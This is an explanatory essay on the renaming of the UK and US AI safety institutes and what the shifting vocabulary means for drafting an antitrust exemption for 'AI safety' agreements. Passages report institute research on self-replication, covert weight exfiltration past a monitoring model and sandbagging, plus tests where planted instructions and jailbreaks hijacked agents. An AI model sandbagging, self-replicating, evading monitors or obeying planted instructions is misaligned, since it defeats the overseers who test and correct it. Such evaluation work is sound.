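# The renaming of the AI safety institutes and what it means for defining "AI safety" in law

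## The institutes, and why an antitrust exemption must say what it covers

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, publishes its methods and advises the rest of government on what the models can do and how they might cause harm. The United Kingdom announced the first one in October 2023, and the United States followed within a week. Both governments have since dropped "safety" from the name. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June and took a third name in autumn 2026.

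The change of vocabulary matters to legislators, who may want to use the same words in a statute. An antitrust exemption, for example, is a statutory rule that shields defined conduct among competitors from some or all antitrust liability. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported an attempt in the US Senate to create one for AI. Anyone drafting such an exemption for AI companies has to state which conduct it covers, and "AI safety" is the obvious first choice of phrase.

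### Two institutes in one week

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to the UK AI Safety Institute, 28 signatories, including the US, China and the EU, agreed there that AI "poses significant risks".

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the UK institute on 26 October. On 2 November the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, published its functions and wrote to a House of Lords committee about it. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) described the institute's creation as moving an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, into a more permanent structure.

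The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its staff would evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research and pass information between government, companies, academics and the public. They would test, for instance, whether a model could help a criminal with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, whether it manipulated people or gave biased answers, and how easily a determined user could break its safeguards. They would also look for abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or self-replicating. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it.

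Ministers gave the institute limited powers. It was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe", and took no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. In the institute's first week, ministers also briefly noted that competition laws can limit what firms tell one another, and suggested that the institute could act as a trusted intermediary.

The US institute dates from the same few days. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Two days later the Commerce Department announced an institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement and standards agency. The announcement came at the British summit, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended (NIST, 2023). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce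 to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists tasks close to NIST's usual work: helping to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments for researchers. The first principle of Biden's order was that AI "must be safe and secure", and the second committed the government to stopping unlawful collusion in the AI market.

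Neither Parliament nor Congress passed an act to create its institute. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry on the British decision, *Established AI Safety Institute*, lists it under the executive branch, and the institute sat inside Donelan's own department. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* traces the American institute to "the direction of President Biden". Governments can found an institute quickly this way, which was surely part of the appeal in the week of a summit.

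A body set up without legislation can be undone quickly. When a legislature creates a body, it writes the name and duties into an act, and changing them takes another act. NIST, for example, was the National Bureau of Standards until Congress renamed it in 1988. The name and duties of the AI institute inside NIST were not written into an act. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it a new name and a new emphasis by announcement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. He needed no vote in Congress, and British ministers needed none in Parliament to rename their institute.

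### Why rivals who agree on safety can end up in court

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, outlaws every "contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would ban much ordinary business, since even a partnership restrains the partners a little. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, says in its guide to the antitrust laws that the Supreme Court long ago limited the ban to unreasonable restraints.

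Judges have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable. They assess most agreements under the rule of reason, using the facts of the market to weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They treat a few kinds of agreement, including price fixing, bid rigging and dividing up markets, as illegal per se, meaning that they condemn the whole category and hear no justification. Agreements to restrict output are ordinarily illegal per se too (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*), and they are the category to worry about here.

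Two developers, A and B, each with a new model nearly ready, might agree that neither will release until both models pass the same test, such as one for giving help with biological weapons. If A's model passes in March but B's fails and takes until September to fix, A's customers wait six months for a product that A, acting alone, would have sold them in March. Even if the developers' motive is excellent, a court could still view this as an agreement between competitors to restrict supply.

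Felstead analyses a closely similar arrangement, a "pausing agreement" from a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, and finds a considerable risk of per se treatment. Small changes in the facts would greatly change the analysis. If A decided on its own to wait, it would not violate section 1, which requires an agreement. If a law ordered both companies to wait, obeying it would not be a violation. If an independent auditor ran fixed, objective tests on both models, the companies would have at least a colourable argument for the rule of reason. Judges also sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to a type of arrangement they have little experience with, and no court has much experience with this one.

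Even under the rule of reason, A and B might lose. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One antitrust expert quoted there doubted that courts can weigh safety at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. In that case, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, and the Court rejected the defense. On this reading, A and B could not justify the delay by showing that it prevented an attack. They would have to show that it was good for competition. They could argue that customers will not buy models they cannot trust, though this is an odd way to defend a bioweapons test.

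Under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), anyone whose business or property is injured by an antitrust violation "shall recover threefold the damages", plus costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. If the six-month delay cost A's customers $100 million, the damages would be $300 million, plus legal fees. Criminal penalties go up to $100 million for a company and ten years in prison for an individual, but prosecutors typically keep those for clear cases such as price fixing. Most states also have their own antitrust laws.

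On 18 September 2026, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a suit of roughly this kind against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so made subscriptions worth less. Their main evidence is that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies publicly responded in agreement the same day. It is unclear whether an exchange of public statements amounts to an agreement under section 1, and the defendants will probably argue that it does not. Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in his essay and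 asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin.

Altman has a point about most safety work. Felstead thinks that testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and building models jointly for evaluation are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that most such projects would probably survive the rule of reason. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own evaluations on each other's public models in 2025 without any exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues that companies have more room than the public debate suggests, and in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* points to several existing routes with different degrees of protection. The serious antitrust risk comes from promises to hold something back. For everything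 else, the obstacle is mostly uncertainty, which Felstead considers a powerful deterrent because a company's lawyers can advise against a project that a court would have allowed.

### Exemption, defense and guidance

People who want to remove that uncertainty often speak of a "waiver" or a "safe harbor", and the words blur several different things.

An exemption takes the conduct it covers outside the antitrust laws. For companies that exchange information about cyber threats, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides that "it shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws". If A and B had an exemption that plainly covered their agreement, a judge could end the case early, because the only question would be whether the agreement fitted the statute's words.

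With a defense, the law still applies to the conduct, and the defendant has to prove that the defense covers it. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial mobilization, provides a defense of this kind. *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) explains that the President may consult industry and approve voluntary agreements among companies that help provide for the national defense. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*, denies participants any immunity or defense except under one subsection, which gives a company a defense if it shows that it kept to the approved terms. The FTC nevertheless describes the provision as a "limited antitrust exemption", so even enforcers use these labels loosely. For A and B, the practical difference between an exemption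 and a defense is who has to prove what and how long they stay in court.

Congress has also offered partial protection from antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act grants no immunity, but it guarantees that courts will judge qualifying research ventures and standards bodies under the rule of reason. Those that notify the government can also limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages. The Act would do little for A and B. It excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, and Felstead concludes that development pauses may fall outside it for that reason.

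Guidance is weaker still. It states how the FTC and the Justice Department will use their own powers, either in general guidelines or in a letter about one company's plans. It doesn't bind judges or private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the four subscribers from filing. The agencies can also withdraw it, as they did in December 2024 with their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. When they invited comments on a replacement in 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, complained that the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that the agencies were still working on the update in July. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before judging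 them.

Most of the specialists whom the Chamber surveyed in November 2026 still preferred guidance to an exemption. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that Congress would lock in rules that technology would then make obsolete, whereas an agency can amend or withdraw outdated guidance. Both worries are sound, and the first is a good reason to draft any exemption narrowly. But because guidance is so easy to change, A and B cannot rely on it for an agreement meant to last years, when the next administration may think differently.

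### The trouble with the obvious words

An exemption lasts longer than guidance, and companies come to depend on it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries are pressing Congress to extend the 2015 law's cybersecurity protections through 2035, with a stopgap due to expire on 11 December 2026. The presidency has changed hands three times since that law passed, but its antitrust exemption still covers the same subject. This is partly because Congress exempted exchanges of a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure", along with help against a "cybersecurity threat", and defined those terms in the act, rather than exempting cooperation on "cybersecurity" in general.

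"AI safety" has no such history. Suppose Congress had passed an exemption in November 2023 for "agreements to promote AI safety" and left the phrase undefined. A and B could have pointed to two new government institutes with those words in their names, and to a published British list of what one of them would test. By the summer of 2025, neither institute used the name. If customers sued in 2027 over the delayed release, their lawyers would argue that the bioweapons test was a matter of security, or standards, or whatever term officials then used, and that the exemption did not cover it. US courts have long read antitrust exemptions narrowly, so the argument would not be frivolous. With triple damages at stake, A's lawyers might well advise against signing the agreement at all. The drafter has to find wording that gives the same agreement the same legal status in 2023 and 2027.

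## The UK institute's change from safety to security, and what other countries did

In its 2023 founding paper for the institute, the British government defined "AI safety" very broadly, as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI". The harms could be deliberate or accidental, could affect one person or the whole world, and could be physical, psychological, social or economic. The government defined "AI security" much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from people who want to disrupt, damage or steal them. The institute's scope included both.

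Ministers described the job just as broadly at the launch. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2 November 2023), the institute would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, which ministers considered extreme but very unlikely.

The summit where the UK government launched the institute had a narrower agenda. In the government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, the organisers said they would concentrate on two dangers: misuse, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, and loss of control. They pointed to other forums, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, for work on other risks. The government therefore used "AI safety" in two senses in the same week, and only the institute's broader sense included bias. The later argument about whether the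 institute changed in 2025 depends a good deal on which sense one starts from.

### The announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had since taken office, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. It was the body's fourth name in two years. The first two were the Foundation Model Taskforce and the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reported that the announcement came days after an international AI summit in Paris, where Britain and the United States had refused to sign the closing agreement.

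The UK government explained the new name in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It said the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team, which would work jointly with the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry). It would also assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider intelligence community. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", but Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change".

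Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons select committee on science and technology, that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI responsibly. He added that the new name met "public expectations" of such a body. Kyle (2025) went further in a written ministerial statement the same day, *AI Security Institute*, telling Parliament that the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

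Both texts include a passage with no equivalent in the Munich release. In it, Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people using them. Loss of control was therefore still part of the institute's work. Someone who read only the release could easily have concluded otherwise, because every example in it involves a person using AI to do harm.

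Kyle's "security" also doesn't match the 2023 definition. The founding paper counts testing whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon as safety work, because the danger is to people and not to the model. In Munich, the government gave that danger as its first example of a security risk. The difference matters to a drafter who might choose "AI security" for a statute because it sounds firmer. An exemption for "AI security" agreements would have covered the bioweapons test that developers A and B agreed on if the legislature had adopted Kyle's usage, but not if it had adopted the British definition of 2023.

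### What the institute worked on afterwards

The AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* in spring 2025, and the trade association techUK (2025) summarised it on 6 May. The agenda sets out six areas of risk, along with research on safeguards and other solutions. Comparing these with the plans in the founding paper is a fair test of whether the institute's work changed.

| Planned in November 2023 | Place in the 2025 agenda |
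|---|---|
| Help for attackers, such as cybercrime and chemical or biological weapons | Kept, and split into cyber misuse, dual-use science and criminal misuse |
| Loss of control | Kept, as "autonomous systems" |
| Strength of safeguards | Kept, as a research team of its own |
| Manipulation, persuasion and psychological effects | Kept, as "human influence" |
| Effects on democracy and on trust in institutions | No area of their own; some overlap with human influence and societal resilience |
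| Biased outputs and systemic discrimination | No area |
| Privacy harms | No area |
| No separate area | "Societal resilience", new in 2025 |

Loss of control got more attention after the renaming. The agenda describes 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet without human help. In a related test, the model has to finish an ordinary job while copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without a second AI system noticing. Staff also planned to study "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test, hiding what it can do. They planned to measure whether models are inclined to preserve themselves or get around controls as well.

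The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could sometimes sandbag when researchers prompted them to, but the institute had no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to sandbag or replicate. In May 2026 the institute published another report, on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

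The institute gave its starkest warning about loss of control in a public letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in November 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). They also thought the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Loss of control was the letter's main subject, although ministers had treated it as a remote possibility three years earlier, when the institute still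 had "safety" in its name.

Other parts of government have followed the institute in treating loss of control as a security matter. In October 2026 ministers said they would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) includes loss of control among these risks. Officials were also working out how to respond to serious incidents caused by AI agents, and how companies might report near misses.

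The work on society is harder to reconcile with the Munich announcement. Under societal resilience, staff planned to use data, interviews and field observation to track how people and businesses use AI. They would look for widespread overreliance on AI, markets that become unstable when many AI agents interact, and economic threats from changes in the labour market. These problems are serious, but they mostly don't involve an attacker. The institute started this research in the year it was renamed, even though a literal reading of the new name would have excluded it.

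The institute also continued to study how AI influences people. In one study, a player acting as a detective chats with a second player and has to guess their gender, and the second player is told either to be honest or to deceive. Researchers put a chatbot in either role to test how well it could mislead people or read their intentions. They also surveyed more than a thousand people about chatbots that behave like humans, and most UK respondents wanted AI to avoid expressing emotions. According to the trends report, people were increasingly using AI to research political issues, and models were becoming more persuasive.

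The criminal misuse team was a real addition to the institute's work. With government partners, the institute wrote a set of requests for technical help with crimes, such as embezzling from a company without triggering its internal controls. It put reworded versions to several models and had another model grade each answer as substantial help, unsubstantial help or a refusal. The agenda states the limits of this method, which used only text and single questions, and measured whether a model would comply rather than whether a criminal would benefit. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the institute planned work on risk modelling, technical research and interventions, but as of July 2025 had not decided what the interventions would be.

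The institute has grown, so dropping "safety" from its name was not a quiet way of winding it down. In February 2024 it had two dozen researchers (AI Safety Institute, 2024). By 2026 the AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding a year and over £15 million in research grants. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October. The new name does not account for all of this, since the government in 2023 had already promised to keep funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade if the need continued.

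The institute dropped bias and discrimination from its stated work. In 2023 ministers planned to test models for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias. Neither subject appears among the six areas of 2025 or the examples of research that the institute gave in 2026. Privacy, which ministers had listed beside them, is also missing from both lists. The government gave up nothing it had promised when it disclaimed freedom of speech, because that was not among the four evaluation areas of 2023.

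Kyle's claim that the work "won't change" was only partly true. It was accurate for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the institute took on more work on crime and societal resilience. Its published remit also changed, from including bias in 2023 to expressly excluding it in 2025. Kyle may well be right that the team's work never centred on bias, since a plan to test for it doesn't prove that much testing took place.

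### Did the name catch up, or did protection narrow?

Ian Hogarth, who has chaired the institute since it was a taskforce without "safety" in its name, said in the Munich release that its focus "from the start has been on security". The founding paper supports this. It lists misuse by malicious actors first among the early priorities and says the institute will draw on experts from defence and national security. Ministers also gave a practical reason for the emphasis. Some national security tests require such sensitive knowledge that only governments can run them. A university can study whether a chatbot is biased, but it can't easily check whether the chatbot's answers include classified information about nerve agents. Perhaps a government institute with limited staff should do the work nobody else can. On this view, the word "safety" led the public to expect more than the institute was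 ever likely to deliver, and the new name describes its work more accurately.

Ministers originally said that the institute's work covered both safety and security, and they publicly named bias as one of the things it would look for. This weakens Hogarth's account. He may be right about what the team cared about most, but that is different from what the government said the institute was for.

The agenda published that spring was much wider than some of the early criticism suggested. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, for example, had reported under the heading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security" that the institute would now be dedicated to countering AI cyber threats.

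Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, worried that the renaming brought the UK institute closer to the Ministry of Defence at a time when AI companies were moving into military work. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed the possibility that the UK institute would examine the dangers of military uses, including cyber vulnerabilities and the theft of sensitive training data. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to these systems being declared safe before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships, and the government had announced one with Anthropic in the press release about the renaming.

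The institute does depend on companies to give it models before release, and it works with them on their safeguards. But this was equally true under the old name. The founding paper said that the institute's research would depend on access to the companies' systems, and that companies might lend it staff. Khlaaf's argument is a good reason to want a more independent evaluator, but restoring the word "safety" would not make the institute more independent.

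The better argument against the change is that discrimination might now be found only after a model is in use. Suppose a new model tends to rank women's job applications below men's. Under the 2023 plan, government testers might have found this before the model's release. Kyle's letter does not describe either of its schemes as testing frontier models before release, so the problem might surface only once recruiters were using the model and applicants had missed out on jobs. In *AI Security Institute*, a ministerial answer to a question in the Lords, Lloyd of Effra (2025) defended this general approach, saying that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, where equality and data protection laws already apply. Those laws give people a remedy after they have been harmed, but testing before release could prevent the harm.

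Critics in Parliament have also objected to the new name. Lord Chris Holmes calls the renaming "not helpful" to public trust in his *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), where he also complains that the government has been unclear about AI safety. In a Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), a speaker asked ministers to "restore safety to the heart of AI policy" and to strengthen the institute's remit in statute. The statutory change would do more, because without it a minister can drop another subject from the institute's work, or bring bias back, with a press release. Asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, promised none and repeated that expert regulators should handle most AI systems.

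### Other countries, their network and the summits

Few governments copied the British wording. Canada and Singapore still had AI safety institutes in July 2026, when both published guidance through the international network that includes the British institute. Japan and South Korea founded AI safety institutes in 2024, and India announced one in January 2025. The United States dropped "safety" four months after Britain, but replaced it with "standards and innovation" rather than "security".

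Whether an institute's English name says "safety" or "security" can be weak evidence of its policy, because the French word *sécurité* can mean either. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives the English name of the French body, INESIA, as the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. Canada's institute also has *sécurité* in its French name, but its English name uses "safety". An English speaker might therefore suspect a difference of policy between the two bodies, even though their French names use the same word.

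The international network of these institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when the US Commerce and State Departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and NIST described it as a global effort "to advance the science of AI safety". Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* described the change as part of a trend.

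UK and US officials described the network's purpose differently. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of testing to keep pace with AI. It also links the network's work to public trust and the adoption of AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives a more political account, saying that the US institute takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The same page credits the network's founding in November 2024 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name the US institute did not take until June 2025.

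A simpler explanation than either may be that the old title no longer described the members by late 2025, since the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names. All the members still tested models, and the word "measurement" didn't commit them to a view about which dangers mattered. It is unclear whether the US government insisted on the change, though it hosted the meeting and had an obvious reason to want it.

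The network's work since then fits the neutral title. Its first guidance document, completed in 2026, advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs. Most of this advice would apply to testing any ability, whether spelling or knowledge of pathogens. A legal exemption for agreements on "AI measurement and evaluation" might well survive a change of government, but because it names the activity instead of the harm, it would not specify what the companies are supposed to prevent. It also would not clearly cover A and B's promise to delay their models, because delaying a model goes beyond testing it.

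The summits moved away from the word "safety" faster than the institutes did. Britain's meeting at Bletchley in November 2023 was the AI Safety Summit. South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Each host chose a title to suit its own aims, so the changing titles are weak evidence that governments stopped worrying about safety. The Paris declaration still asked for AI that was "safe" as well as "secure and trustworthy", according to Infosecurity Magazine. About 60 nations, including China and India, endorsed it. Britain refused because of concerns about national security and "global governance", and announced its Security Institute three days after the summit.

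British ministers have since returned to the word "safety" without changing the institute's name. When he announced new funding in October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he wanted Britain to lead the world in "AI safety and security". The title of a speech he gave that month, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), also used both ideas. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he would put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to Self, Burnham wants international agreement on human control of AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping the technology away from people who would misuse it, but he did not list bias.

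## The US institute and its three names, 2023 to 2026

The US institute changed its name twice in about sixteen months, but its tasks and its freedom to publish changed at different times and for different reasons. NIST reportedly rewrote its terms for outside researchers before the first renaming. Between the two renamings, the institute lost two directors, and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its reports on AI models.

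### The institute under Biden

At the launch in November 2023, the Commerce Department described the institute's work mostly as standards and testing. The White House said the same day that the institute would also write technical guidance for regulators on watermarking, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, summarises the mission as leading US efforts on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models. The institute could not regulate anyone, so its testing depended on companies agreeing to take part.

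Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the institute in August 2024. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, the institute then carried out the first joint US and UK government evaluation of a model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers examined the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to break its safeguards. The US team used publicly available jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), which worked in most cases. The institute published this result about a leading American product and named the company.

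NIST also lists a second joint test with the British and two public drafts of guidelines for developers. In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce called TRAINS, in which it works with the defense, energy and homeland security departments to test models for national security risks.

The institute's published tests therefore concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and safeguards, even though its announced remit also included discrimination and privacy.

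### New terms for NIST's partners

The institute also ran a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other groups, which joined by signing a research agreement with NIST. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a new version of the agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it wanted from members. It had also dropped a request for tools to find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models, along with work on labelling AI-generated content. Instead, it asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

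*Wired* based its account on the agreement itself, which NIST sent to members without announcing the changes. The agreement is good evidence of what NIST asked its partners to work on, but weaker evidence of what the institute's own staff did, because it governed outside researchers. The timing is still significant, because NIST was removing the phrase "AI safety" from its paperwork three months before the institute lost "Safety" from its name.

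NIST continued in this direction after the renaming. In 2026 it described a consortium that would focus on AI innovation and adoption, with six groups working on measurement and evaluation.

### Howard Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first renaming, he listed tasks for the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. The table compares Lutnick's list with the institute's earlier work. "Dropped" means that a task is missing from the list, though other parts of NIST could still take it on.

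| Function | Status in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | Continued, but for the security of AI systems only |
| Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Continued |
| Testing for national security risks | Continued, with a new focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Joint work with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Continued |
| Comparing US and adversary models, and tracking foreign adoption and competition | New |
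| Checking adversaries' models for backdoors and foreign influence | New |
| Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of US technology | New |
| Standards for authenticating AI-generated content | Dropped |
| Guidance on algorithmic discrimination and privacy | Dropped |

Lutnick kept the voluntary agreements, which were the institute's main source of access to unreleased models. CAISI expanded the agreements in 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to provide versions of their models with few or no guardrails, on terms similar to those that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted in 2024. Testers want such versions because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to give detailed information about them to someone who breaks its safeguards.

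Lutnick's examples of "demonstrable risks" were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, all of which the institute already worked on. The word "demonstrable" was new, and suggests that he wanted the institute to pay less attention to dangers nobody had yet shown to exist. In mid-2025 the obvious example was loss of control. Biden's 2023 order had treated a model's ability to evade human control through deception as one sign of a dangerous system, and Lutnick's list contains nothing similar. But he introduced his examples with "such as", so CAISI could still work on loss of control once the risk could be demonstrated.

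The 2023 announcement included nothing like CAISI's work on adversaries' models. CAISI was to measure how good these models were and how widely people were adopting them, and to check them for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and can trigger later. Checking for backdoors protects a model's users, while tracking adoption shows the government who is ahead commercially, which is useful but has little to do with preventing harm.

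The institute's work abroad changed the most in purpose. In 2024 it had helped found an international network for cooperation on AI safety. Lutnick now wanted it to resist foreign regulation of American technology and help secure US "dominance" of international AI standards. For a small office that also looks for flaws in AI models, these jobs can conflict. If CAISI published a serious flaw in an American model, it would help the foreign regulators it was supposed to resist.

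Lutnick also justified the change by saying that officials had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". It is unclear which of the institute's standards he meant, since all were voluntary. Carvao (2025), of Harvard's Kennedy School, found his language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick also promised that AI systems would stay secure under national security standards. Carvao concluded that the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw more continuity and welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

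Carson is right that Lutnick left the testing largely intact, but Carvao is right that the institute's purpose changed, since all three new tasks concern foreign competitors or governments. Someone who saw only the new name would probably have expected the testing to stop.

### CAISI's evaluations

In autumn 2025, CAISI published its best-known early evaluation, which compared several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. In one experiment, the testers gave AI agents an ordinary task and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American agents to follow the planted instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly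 malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The AI Safety Institute had run the same kind of tests on Claude a year earlier. In the same report, CAISI also measured how often models repeated false or misleading claims that favour the Chinese Communist Party, and found four times as many from DeepSeek's models. This measurement was part of looking for foreign influence, a task that Lutnick had added.

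CAISI evaluated a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. Staff ranked its capabilities against those of other models using nine public benchmarks, in fields such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity, and a private test of their own. In the private test, a model rewrites software tools in a different programming language. Such a ranking is useful for tracking competition, but a high score in mathematics doesn't make a model safe or dangerous.

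CAISI also examined American systems. In 2025 its staff found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a hijacking attack, they could take over the agent about half the time. They reported the problem to OpenAI, which fixed the flaws and then disclosed them, so the public learned about this work partly through the company.

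In March 2026 CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented five focus areas in an update from NIST (2026): supporting the adoption of AI across the US economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI and protecting it from adversaries. None of the five mentions the risk that an American model could help someone build a weapon, although Lutnick had put work on that risk near the top of his list nine months earlier. The institute's stated priorities had changed again without a change of name. The list came from a short slide and may leave out continuing work; the institute's chemical weapons research, for example, did continue.

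### The third name

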